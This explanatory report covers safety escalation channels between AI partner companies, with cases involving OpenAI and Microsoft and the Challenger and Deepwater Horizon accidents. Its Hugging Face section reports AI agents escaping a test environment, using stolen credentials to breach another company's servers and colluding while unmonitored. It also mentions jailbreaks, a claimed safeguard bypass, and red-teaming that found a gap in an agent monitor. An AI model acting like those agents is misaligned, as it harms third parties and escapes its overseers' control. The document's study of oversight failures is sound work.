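# Safety escalation channels between partner companies in AI development

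## What a safety escalation channel is and how AI partnerships divide responsibility

A safety escalation channel is a defined route for raising a safety concern with someone who has the power to act on it. Many companies run one for their own staff, typically a hotline or a compliance office. Running one is harder in AI development because partner companies often share the work on a single system. One develops the model, another hosts or sells it, and others test it or supply the people who label its data and moderate its outputs.

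Suppose an engineer at a cloud company sees a partner release a new model to customers but can find no record of the safety review the two companies had agreed it must pass first. The engineer does not work for the developer and cannot tell whether the review took place. The engineer's manager has sales targets that depend on the launch.

### The steps a concern must pass

For that observation to change anything, someone has to notice the missing review, judge it serious, and report it. The report has to reach an intake, the person or body that first receives it and decides where it goes. Then someone must investigate, and someone with authority must act, in this case by pausing the model or ordering the review. Finally, the engineer should hear back.

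The International Organization for Standardization's *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) divides the handling of a report into four steps: receiving, assessing, addressing and concluding. All four happen after someone has made a report. Whether anyone makes one depends on what people can see from their position and what they expect to happen if they speak up, and hotline staff control neither.

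A single weak step can sharply reduce the share of concerns that lead to corrective action. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six steps up to the corrective action succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others. About 53% of concerns would then get through (0.9 to the sixth power). If one of those steps succeeded only half the time, as might happen where a report has to cross into another company, the figure would drop to about 30%. A reply to the engineer comes too late to help fix the hazard, but it probably affects whether the engineer reports the next one.

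The meaning of "investigate" also depends on the type of concern. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) sets a target of acknowledging a misconduct report within two business days. The report also gets an investigator, an update within 30 days and, for some types of case, a later check for retaliation (harm done to someone because they reported or might report). The policy lists these deadlines only for misconduct. For an AI safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team and subject experts instead ask whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, which OpenAI states is not a formal investigation. The processes differ because an unsafe model may involve no wrongdoer, only a disputed judgment about risk, but the difference leaves the person reporting the hazard with a less definite promise.

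### Four ways for a warning to travel

Voice means speaking up about problems in ordinary work, short of a formal report, as when the engineer raises the missing review in a launch meeting. Internal reporting means going to one's own employer or using a channel the employer provides. External reporting means going to a regulator, a legislator, a journalist or the public. OpenAI prefers ordinary discussion for most safety concerns because judging them takes a lot of context. When discussion fails or feels unsafe, staff can use its compliance team or an anonymous line. They may also go to an outside authority at any time without telling the company.

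A message from the engineer directly to the developer fits none of these terms well. It does not go to the public or an authority, and it is internal only if the engineer's employer has provided that route.

Under automatic incident notification, a company must inform another company when a specified event occurs, so no employee has to volunteer the information. The EU's AI Act contains such a rule for high-risk systems. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires an organisation that identifies a serious incident while using such a system to immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. In the Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 30*. The rule does not bind anyone yet because the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027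 for some systems and 2028 for others, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Even an automatic duty depends on someone inside the company recognising that an incident is serious.

The terms in this area are easily confused. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reserves "incident reporting" for formal notice to a public authority after a defined event. It uses "information sharing" for the continuing exchange of safety knowledge, and "incident response" for containing and repairing the damage. It also warns that a mechanism for receiving reports is not the same as the capacity to act on them, which is equally true of a hotline.

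### Who sees the hazard and who can stop it

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody in an AI supply chain fully understands how the whole system works. Developers understand their models' limitations and known failure modes but not how customers will use the models. The companies that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically capable, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. Users understand their own purposes best but may never learn of weaknesses that others found earlier in the supply chain. How this knowledge is divided depends on the kind of partnership.

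When a developer sells through a cloud distributor, the distributor may be the only company monitoring what customers do. Anthropic requires human review of traffic to its Claude Fable 5 models as a condition of access. On Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses to sell access to models, AWS performs that review itself. According to AWS's *Data retention*, it keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and does not share them with the developer. An earlier version, from June 2026, required customers to permit sharing with the developer before they could use certain models. A change in contract terms can therefore stop a company from seeing a hazard even though the model has not changed. AWS may suspend a customer who breaks the rules, under the terms in its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, while Anthropic is responsible for fixing flaws in the model itself.

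A product integrator builds the model into something it sells under its own name. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI toys*, reported on Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore toymaker FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's technology. Researchers at the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, found that the toy explained how to find and light matches and talked at length about sex. OpenAI then suspended FoloToy's access. Either company could have stopped the hazard, FoloToy by withdrawing the bear and OpenAI by cutting off the model, but the warning that prompted the suspension came from outside both companies. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that companies building on a model report problems to its developer, which would at least give the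 partners a way to pass on such warnings themselves.

A developer's extended workforce is the contractors and agency staff who work on its systems but have another employer. Those who label data or moderate outputs can see a model misbehave. Their agency can withdraw its labour, but only the developer can retrain the model or hold back its release. OpenAI includes these workers in its policy, and asks them in a footnote to go to their primary employer first if the matter does not involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The employer then tells OpenAI "as appropriate". The footnote belongs to the passage on misconduct, and the passage on AI safety concerns has no equivalent, so a labeller who sees a dangerous output could reasonably be unsure which route to take.

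Outside evaluators are in almost the opposite position to integrators, because they may be able to examine a model in depth but have no control over it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines embedded evaluators, who are outside testers with employee-like access inside an AI company. In the first pilot, in March 2026, one person from the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found several unknown vulnerabilities, including a bug that left some agent activity unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. METR's public report describes no formal process that would have applied if Anthropic had declined to fix a vulnerability. The paper recommends sending findings to a named senior employee, then to the board if they are serious or unresolved,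 and eventually, in exceptional cases, to a government body.

Finally, rival developers exchange warnings without building anything together. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the Forum's *Progress Update*, they have since exchanged security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. A company that discovers a jailbreak may suspect that it also works on a competitor's model, but only the competitor can patch that model.

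### What a company boundary adds

Two teams at the same company that disagree about a release can take the dispute to someone who manages both, but the cloud engineer and the developer's launch team have no manager in common. Their companies have a contract, and perhaps a joint committee. Otherwise, one side has to raise the disagreement through its own management to an executive, who takes it to an executive at the other company, who then passes it down to the other team. This takes time, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) stresses that reducing risk depends on timely access to knowledge across the chain.

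Confidentiality hinders communication about risks even when everyone means well. The engineer may not know whether the partnership agreement permits a direct question about test results. Reed and colleagues think commercial confidentiality is the most likely reason that knowledge of risks stays with the company that has it. They also describe a harder case, where the risk arises only from the interaction of components that different companies supplied, so none of the companies knows about it.

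*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises interviews with engineers in which Widder and Nafus found that people working on modular systems tend to accept responsibility only for the components they directly control. An engineer could therefore sincerely conclude that the safety review is the developer's responsibility. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which poor record-keeping makes it difficult even to find the party able to repair a failure.

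Commercial dependence gives people a motive to reach that conclusion. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators may soften their findings if they rely on the developer for future work. They suggest that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and observe a cooling-off period before joining a company they assessed. A labelling agency with one large client, or a toymaker with one model supplier, presumably faces the same pressure, and cooling-off periods would do little to reduce it.

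Protection from retaliation also often covers only a company's own employees. A covered person is someone whom a law or policy allows to use a channel or protects for using it. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), offers its concern channels and protection to "Microsoft employees". In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said it kept its whistleblowing policy private because the policy "only applies to xAI employees". ISO defines possible whistleblowers much more broadly, including the staff of joint-venture partners, contractors and suppliers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that developers may need additional reporting channels and legal frameworks to extend protection to contractors and third parties.

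### Five channel designs

Partners could arrange their channels in at least five ways, which can be combined.

1. Separate channels: each company runs a channel for its own people only. The engineer reports to the cloud company, which decides whether to contact the developer.
2. Mutual-access channels: each company opens its channel to its partners' people, so the engineer can report directly to the developer.
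3. Shared board: a joint committee of the partners receives concerns and decides on releases. The Deployment Safety Board that reviewed releases of OpenAI models was such a body if, as some accounts have it, OpenAI ran it jointly with Microsoft.
4. Independent intake: a body outside all the partners receives reports and passes them to the responsible company.
5. Regulator channel: reports go directly to a public authority. The EU opened a secure tool for reporting concerns under its AI Act in November 2025, as Transformer reported in *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

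### What "effective" means

ISO defines effectiveness as the "extent to which planned activities are realized and planned results are achieved". This definition works for auditing a company against its own plan, but a company that planned very little could score well. Comparing channels across companies requires outcomes that an outsider could measure.

| Outcome | Possible measure | What a partnership complicates |
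|---|---|---|
| Use | Reports per 1,000 covered people; the share of those who saw a hazard and reported it | Partners may not disclose how many of their people work on the system |
| Speed | Days from report to acknowledgement, and to a decision by someone with authority | The clock may restart when a report changes companies |
| Substantiation | Share of investigated reports whose facts the investigator confirms, wholly or partly | A partner may hold the evidence |
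| Correction | Share of confirmed reports that lead to a fix, a delayed release or a suspended customer | The company that confirms the hazard may be unable to remove it |
| Retaliation | Share of reporters who suffer harm for reporting, from follow-up surveys and employment records | The harm may come from a partner, for example through a lost contract |

An investigator can confirm that an expense claim was false, but a concern about what an AI model might do after release can be reasonable and still never come true. It makes more sense to count such a concern as substantiated when the facts behind it are confirmed, such as that a review was missing, than to wait for harm to follow.

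Few figures are available on how often staff at AI companies use whistleblowing channels or how the cases end. Karl Koch, founder of a campaign for AI whistleblowers, has asked the companies to publish them. When Transformer covered the campaign in December 2025, OpenAI was the only major AI company with a public whistleblowing policy, and it had not committed to releasing these figures.

The number of reports is the easiest figure to collect, but it is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on both how many hazards exist and what share of them people report. Ten reports could mean that people reported a tenth of 100 hazards or half of 20. If the count doubles the next year, the system may have become more dangerous or the staff more trusting, and a fall is just as hard to interpret. The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad definitions of an incident can produce so many reports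 that they obscure the serious ones. The count can also be wrong if both partner companies log the same incident or each leaves it to the other.

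## Cases from AI partnerships

Four disputes between 2022 and 2026, all involving OpenAI, are documented well enough to trace a safety concern from person to person. Microsoft, which sells products built on OpenAI's models, was the partner in two. The other two concern OpenAI's dealings with a company that its AI agents attacked and with outside safety organisations.

### Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India

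By 2022, Microsoft and OpenAI already had a release gate, a review that a model or feature must pass before deployment. In a paper for the UK's AI safety summit, Microsoft (2023) described a "joint Microsoft-OpenAI Deployment Safety Board" (DSB) whose processes dated from 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or a later deployment. Staff documented for the DSB how they had identified, measured and managed the risks. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product. The paper listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint process.

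In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on users in India through its Bing search engine before the DSB had reviewed or cleared the model, although OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz described the test in a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, which Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) summarises. A month later Rosie Campbell, who had joined OpenAI's safety staff in 2021, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. She said that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the DSB evaluated it, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

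At least one OpenAI employee knew what had happened in India and thought it was serious. The employee pulled aside Tasha McCauley, a director of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, as she was leaving a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" there. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. The New Yorker passage, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, includes a comment from Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI: "It just was kind of completely ignored."

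The employee's question reached someone with power over the chief executive only because the two happened to meet, and only after Microsoft had exposed users to the model. It is less clear where the information had stopped before that. Madhyamam Online reports both that OpenAI had advised against the test and that its leadership did not know of it at the time. Both can be true if the advice came from staff below the leadership, or if it concerned GPT-4 in Bing generally. The second possibility has some support. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* recounts a 2023 Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about the risks of adding a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to Bing. The failure lay between OpenAI's staff and Altman if he did not know of the India test when he briefed the directors, and between Altman and the board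 if he did.

On either reading, OpenAI had warned Microsoft, but Microsoft controlled Bing and the warning did not stop the test.

Microsoft's account of the India tests changed. Its spokesperson Frank Shaw told The New York Times that they had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. In 2023, Microsoft had told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 "based on earlier models".

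Users had meanwhile been complaining to Microsoft directly. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, posted on the company's support forum that a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had written "you are irrelevant and doomed". Fortune (2023) could not confirm that the replies were authentic but found them similar to those the new Bing gave reporters three months later. Microsoft confirmed that Sydney was a precursor of the new Bing. The company was testing several models in India, so Gupta may not have been talking to GPT-4. Safety boards can easily overlook complaints made this way. A customer forum belongs to the company that sells the product, and the developer does not hear about a complaint unless somebody forwards it.

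#### Whose board was it?

Accounts differ on whether the DSB was joint. Microsoft, The New Yorker's reporters and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, all describe it as joint. Reports from the trial tend to present it as OpenAI's own. Shopifreaks calls it "the company's", and Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, refers to "an internal safety board".

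Microsoft's paper is probably the best evidence, because it comes from one of the two parties and Microsoft had little to gain by claiming a share in a review process it had bypassed. But Microsoft wrote it about a year after the test, for a government audience, and "joint" could mean anything from shared paperwork to a mutual veto. Judging the design depends on which arrangement existed. If both companies ran the DSB, Microsoft skipped a procedure it had helped to write, and the shared board failed because one member could deploy without it. If the DSB was OpenAI's, the episode more closely resembles a customer ignoring its supplier's safety process.

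#### What OpenAI's directors knew

The directors also relied on Altman to tell them what the DSB had decided. In winter 2022 he told them that it had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, asked for the approval documents and learned that the DSB had approved only one. She found the discrepancy because the review had produced records and she thought to ask for them. The directors got no similar warning about the India test, which had no approval and therefore no approval documents.

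Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a deposition played at the trial in May 2026 that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". While questioning an expert witness, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. Molo made this claim as a premise in a question, and Murati's answer about the supposed exemption does not establish it.

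The witnesses had different interests. Musk owns a competing AI company and was seeking $150 billion in damages, to be paid to OpenAI's charitable arm, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Murati runs another AI startup, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive in 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss her account as hostility. Altman rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

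The jury found for OpenAI on Musk's claims about the company's charitable mission. It did not decide who had to approve the India test or what Altman told Murati about the exemption.

An employee today could not learn from the partnership's public terms which body to approach with a safety concern. Under the agreement that Microsoft and OpenAI announced in October 2025, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The companies' summary mentions "appropriate safety guardrails" for models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that outperforms people at most work), but sets out no joint review of releases. Each company has described its own review. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, and a board committee oversees major releases (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes extra governance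 steps for models with certain high-risk capabilities, such as helping people build chemical or biological weapons.

### The Microsoft engineer and the image generator

In late 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He did not work on the generator and had been testing it in his spare time. He reported his finding to Microsoft on 1 December, and Microsoft told him to report it to OpenAI himself. Jones described these events in a letter to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state, which the news site GeekWire published in January 2024.

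Jones had heard nothing back from OpenAI by 14 December, when he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking its board to withdraw DALL-E 3. He told his managers about the post. According to Jones, his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it, and he did. He wrote that he repeatedly asked the lawyers for their reasons but never received them.

The companies disputed that Jones had found a real flaw. OpenAI said it had investigated his report immediately after receiving it on 1 December and had confirmed that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said that its own tests found no bypass of the filters in its products, and that one of its senior product leaders had also passed Jones's feedback to OpenAI. It said it had recommended its internal channels so that staff could check the concern before anyone made it public.

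Jones's account and OpenAI's are compatible in one important respect, since OpenAI may well have investigated within hours and still told Jones nothing. Without a reply, Jones could not tell whether anyone had investigated, and two weeks later he went public. A short message explaining the result might have persuaded him, or drawn out details that the investigators had missed. But each company had some reason to regard the reply as the other's job, because Jones worked for Microsoft and his report concerned OpenAI's model.

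Jones had also found that Microsoft's product, by then called Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised images in response to fairly ordinary prompts. This second concern was harder to answer by testing a single technique. He asked Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. When Microsoft would not, he asked for a warning to users and a mature age rating on the Android app. In March 2024 he wrote to the US Federal Trade Commission and to Microsoft's board. Hayden Field of CNBC reported the letters, and also that Jones had learned from the product's team that it received more than a thousand feedback messages a day and could deal only with the worst problems.

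Within days, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts Jones had shown to CNBC. This partly supports the second concern but does not show whether the first was correct. It also suggests that Microsoft responded faster to publicity than to three months of internal reporting, although the company may already have been preparing some of the changes.

Jones could reach both companies, but no one was responsible for the concern across both, able to decide whether the fault lay in OpenAI's model or Microsoft's filters, and obliged to tell him the answer. OpenAI's channel was open to him as an outsider, but opening a partner's channel to outsiders does not by itself give anyone that responsibility.

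### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information they needed for a task. Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had warned top executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported the exchange in an article that Business Standard ran as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).

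The warning reached people with the authority to act on it, and they answered, so the headline's word "ignored" is not quite right. They put the release date first and, according to the employees, introduced no new security protocols. A hotline would have added little except perhaps a record and some protection for the employees. It might have helped to require that someone other than the executives responsible for the schedule decide such a dispute, or at least that the executives write down why they accept the risk.

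It is uncertain whether better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Monitoring can catch an escape early but does not make one impossible, and the emails, as reported, were about monitoring in general and did not predict an attack on another company. A link is still plausible. Karl Koch, who campaigns for AI whistleblowers, writes with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) that OpenAI did not monitor the reasoning of the agents involved, even after catching them breaking confinement to collude. The article is commentary by advocates, so its account of OpenAI's conduct calls for more caution than the Times report, which is based on messages the reporters read.

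According to the same commentary, Hugging Face announced the breach first. OpenAI then disclosed that its agents were responsible, saying they had "slipped out of control". The order of the announcements does not show when the companies first spoke privately or how quickly OpenAI understood what had happened. The months before the attack matter more for Hugging Face. It was not building anything with the OpenAI team that ran the tests, and it had no seat on any board that reviewed them. The employees' concern stayed within OpenAI, although the risk extended to companies that had no reason to expect it.

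Automatic incident notification would have helped only with the aftermath. Under the EU's rule, warnings go to the supply chain and the authorities, but Hugging Face was a victim outside that chain. A useful rule would have to require developers to notify anyone their agents may have harmed. Koch and the co-authors list further incidents, including agents' actions on a German-language wiki and an Australian Medicare site. They also say that OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Altman said of the delays, "We have not been as fast as we would have liked."

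Independent security researchers told the Times that they had found bugs exposing OpenAI employees' internal communications, and flaws that would have let them read the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story, that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) summarises early reports that some of the material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

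The researchers replied around 9 October with a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. They denied dealing with external parties "outside the mandates of our jobs". OpenAI responded the same day that an investigation had found that "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Chan (2026) reports both positions in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* for the Associated Press and notes that OpenAI gave no more specific reason.

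The three describe rather different events:

| Researcher | Work or event at issue | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Contact for METR, the evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI said the reason was how Korbak communicated with METR, and gave no details; talking to METR was part of the job |
| Balesni | Work with other companies on a commitment to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring | Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing material; OpenAI objected to "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" |
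| Wang | An executive's email, which an IT error had left accessible | Wang opened it by accident and reported it within minutes |

These accounts come from people contesting their own dismissal, and OpenAI may hold evidence that would change how convincing the accounts are. It may also have legitimate reasons not to publish that evidence, such as the privacy of the people involved or the sensitivity of the material. Even if the company found that someone broke a policy, it may have had other reasons for firing them too. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

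Both sides could be partly right. If Korbak gave METR's investigators something they needed but the information policy did not allow to leave the company, Korbak could sincerely describe that as part of the job while OpenAI sincerely described it as a violation. Deciding between the accounts would require knowing what each researcher shared or opened, what written permission they had, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by staff who had never raised safety concerns. Koch and the co-authors emphasise that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside evaluator. That timing is awkward for OpenAI, but it fits either explanation.

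The dismissals could deter other staff even if OpenAI was justified. The researchers wrote that communications about their departure had already chilled the company's culture of open disagreement, but they have a stake in the matter, and nobody has published a measurement of the effect. Colleagues know that three people who worked on safety lost their jobs over sensitive information, but not exactly what those people did. Cautious employees who are unsure what is forbidden might therefore avoid some legitimate contact with evaluators. Wang's account, if accurate, would also discourage people from promptly admitting a mistake.

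Other AI partnerships can face the same difficulty as OpenAI, because a message from a developer to an evaluator or a rival can be both a safety warning and a confidentiality breach. OpenAI's policy lets staff approach outside authorities, but this may not cover METR, which is a private nonprofit. A company can reduce the ambiguity by listing in advance what its contact person may share and naming a colleague to decide doubtful cases quickly. This would also give the company a clearer basis for discipline.

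### The missing successes

In three of these four cases, the concern reached someone senior. McCauley heard about India, OpenAI investigated Jones's report, and OpenAI's executives answered the emails about monitoring. Easier reporting would not have been enough in any of the three. The concerns stalled because the recipient could not stop the partner, did not reply, or had a release date to meet. The cases show that these failures happen even in well-funded companies with formal review.

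Publicly known cases are no guide to how often escalation fails. Suppose two partners receive 200 concerns in a year, resolve 190 quietly and fail to resolve ten, and four of those ten reach the press. The public sees four failures and no successes, just as it would if the partners had failed 100 times and four of those failures had leaked. Successes rarely become news, and companies have commercial reasons to keep even a well-handled flaw private. METR's public report of Anthropic's quick bug fix is an exception.

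The cases also over-represent certain kinds of failure, because they became public through a lawsuit, leaked messages and the persistence of people willing to sign a letter. An employee who noticed a hazard and said nothing would not appear in those records. OpenAI's prominence in all four cases may likewise reflect close scrutiny by journalists and litigants as much as any difference between its channels and its competitors'.

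## Accidents in which several companies shared responsibility

Official accident investigators usually get far better access to witnesses and records than journalists reporting on AI partnerships. Investigators' reports on three accidents let readers follow safety information from one company to another, in one case hour by hour.

A warning can fail because the people with the power to act never hear it, or because they hear it and decide against it. A new channel can help with the first problem. For the second, the important questions are who made the decision, what proof they demanded and whether anyone could appeal.

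### Challenger: an objection that stopped halfway

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where cold had stiffened the rubber O-ring seals. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the work. Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and Jesse Moore, NASA's head of space flight, were above Marshall's managers in the launch decision.

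The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* reconstructs the evening before the launch. Thiokol's engineers in Utah had heard that the temperature would be about 26°F at launch. In a teleconference that began at 8:45 p.m., their vice president Robert Lund recommended against launching below 53°F, the coldest the seals had been on any earlier flight. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, disputed Thiokol's reading of the data.

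Thiokol asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, who ran Marshall's shuttle office, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

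Reinartz's deputy had urged him earlier that evening to alert Aldrich, and Reinartz told the Commission that he himself decided not to. Shortly before midnight he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, but neither mentioned the seals. Mulloy said that the seals were a matter for his own level, that the two sides had resolved it, and that the launch broke no written criteria. Aldrich, Moore and the launch director testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objection.

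The engineers correctly identified which component would fail and why, and they reported the problem the day before the accident. Managers at Thiokol and Marshall overruled their objection, and the officials above those managers never heard about it.

Why they overruled it is still in dispute. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management gave way at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer". Boisjoly and Lund both said that the burden of proof had been reversed. Thiokol normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night it was trying to prove that launching would be unsafe. Mason testified that Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

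The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a rival explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision*. She argued that NASA and Thiokol had gradually come to treat O-ring damage as normal because flight after flight returned safely, a process she called the "normalization of deviance". She also argued that the people on the call were mostly following their organisations' rules.

The Rogers Commission's evidence on the Challenger accident shows that NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it did not send Aldrich's office the reports it should have. Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, had waived a formal launch constraint six times in a row without the knowledge of Aldrich or Moore, who were senior shuttle managers. On the call the night before the launch, Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, could not quantify the danger when asked, and another participant pointed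 out that soot had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. By the standards both organisations usually applied, the engineers' case against launching was weak. The Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the faulty joint as an acceptable flight risk.

The two explanations are partly compatible, but they call for different remedies. Customer pressure seems to better explain why Thiokol reversed itself within half an hour, while Vaughan's account seems to better explain why Reinartz saw nothing worth passing on. Protecting engineers from retaliation helps when they are under pressure, but managers who regard the damage as normal will not report it even through a safe channel.

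Another contractor's warning did reach Aldrich on the morning of the launch. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice on the launch pad could damage it. The head of Rockwell's shuttle division told his managers to make sure NASA understood that the company thought it unsafe to launch. By his own account, one of them told the meeting that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Aldrich took this as a reservation, not a request to stop. The Commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous, but it also criticised NASA for apparently expecting a contractor to prove the danger. The ice did not cause the accident, but the two organisations had discussed it in the same room and come away with different ideas of what Rockwell had recommended.

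### Deepwater Horizon: test results without a warning

On 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out and the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded, killing 11 workers. BP leased the rig from Transocean, which employed 79 of the 126 people on board, according to the law firm Parker Waichman. Halliburton supplied the cement that was supposed to seal the bottom of the well.

Halliburton tested the cement four times in February and April, and only the last test showed that the mix would hold, according to a Fox News report on the findings of a presidential commission's staff. BP had only one of the results, which Halliburton had emailed on 8 March and which indicated that the cement could fail. WBUR (2010) quotes the commission's chief investigator, who found no indication that Halliburton had flagged the problem or that BP was concerned.

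Newspapers drew opposite conclusions from these findings. The Los Angeles Times' *Tests warned of cement problems before well’s blowout* (2010) reported that both companies knew of the bad results and used the cement anyway. The Spokesman-Review's *Cement key in oil well’s failure* reported that Halliburton had not told BP. Both accounts are defensible, because BP had received the data but apparently no explanation of what it meant.

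Halliburton did not share the favourable result with BP before pumping the cement, and may not have had the result itself by then. The company later said that it had run that test on a different mixture, and that its tests of the final mixture did not cover foam stability. If so, neither company knew whether the cement in the well was stable.

Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, a Halliburton adviser recommended that BP use 21 centralizers, devices that hold a pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP overruled the advice and used six. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill opens its chapter on the blowout with a line from a BP engineer's email about the decision: "who cares, it's done, end of story". It is less clear how serious a warning the advice was. In Oil & Gas Journal's *Halliburton officials defend Macondo well's cement job*,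 a Halliburton executive said that the uneven cement expected from six centralizers was common in the Gulf and had caused no alarm. Halliburton was facing blame for the disaster by then, so it had reason not to say that it had foreseen one.

The commission's staff stressed that unstable cement was not the only cause of the blowout, or even the most crucial one. Drillers know that cement sometimes fails, so they check the seal before relying on it. BP cancelled one such check. On the day of the explosion, BP's supervisors and Transocean's crew ran another, a pressure test, and wrongly concluded that the well had passed.

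Both companies had given workers formal authority to stop a job they thought unsafe, but people who believe a test has succeeded have no reason to use it.

Some of Transocean's crew also feared reporting problems. Inspectors from Lloyd's Register, whom Transocean had hired to examine its safety culture, spent five days on the rig in March 2010 and spoke to at least 40 workers. About 54% said they feared reprisals for reporting problems, compared with 43% across four Transocean rigs including this one, according to Energy Voice. If only 40 people answered, chance could easily explain the difference. The survey concerned matters such as dropped objects and damaged equipment, and it did not cover BP's or Halliburton's staff. It is good evidence of poor psychological safety among the crew a month before the blowout, but it does not show that anyone kept quiet about the cement or the pressure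 test.

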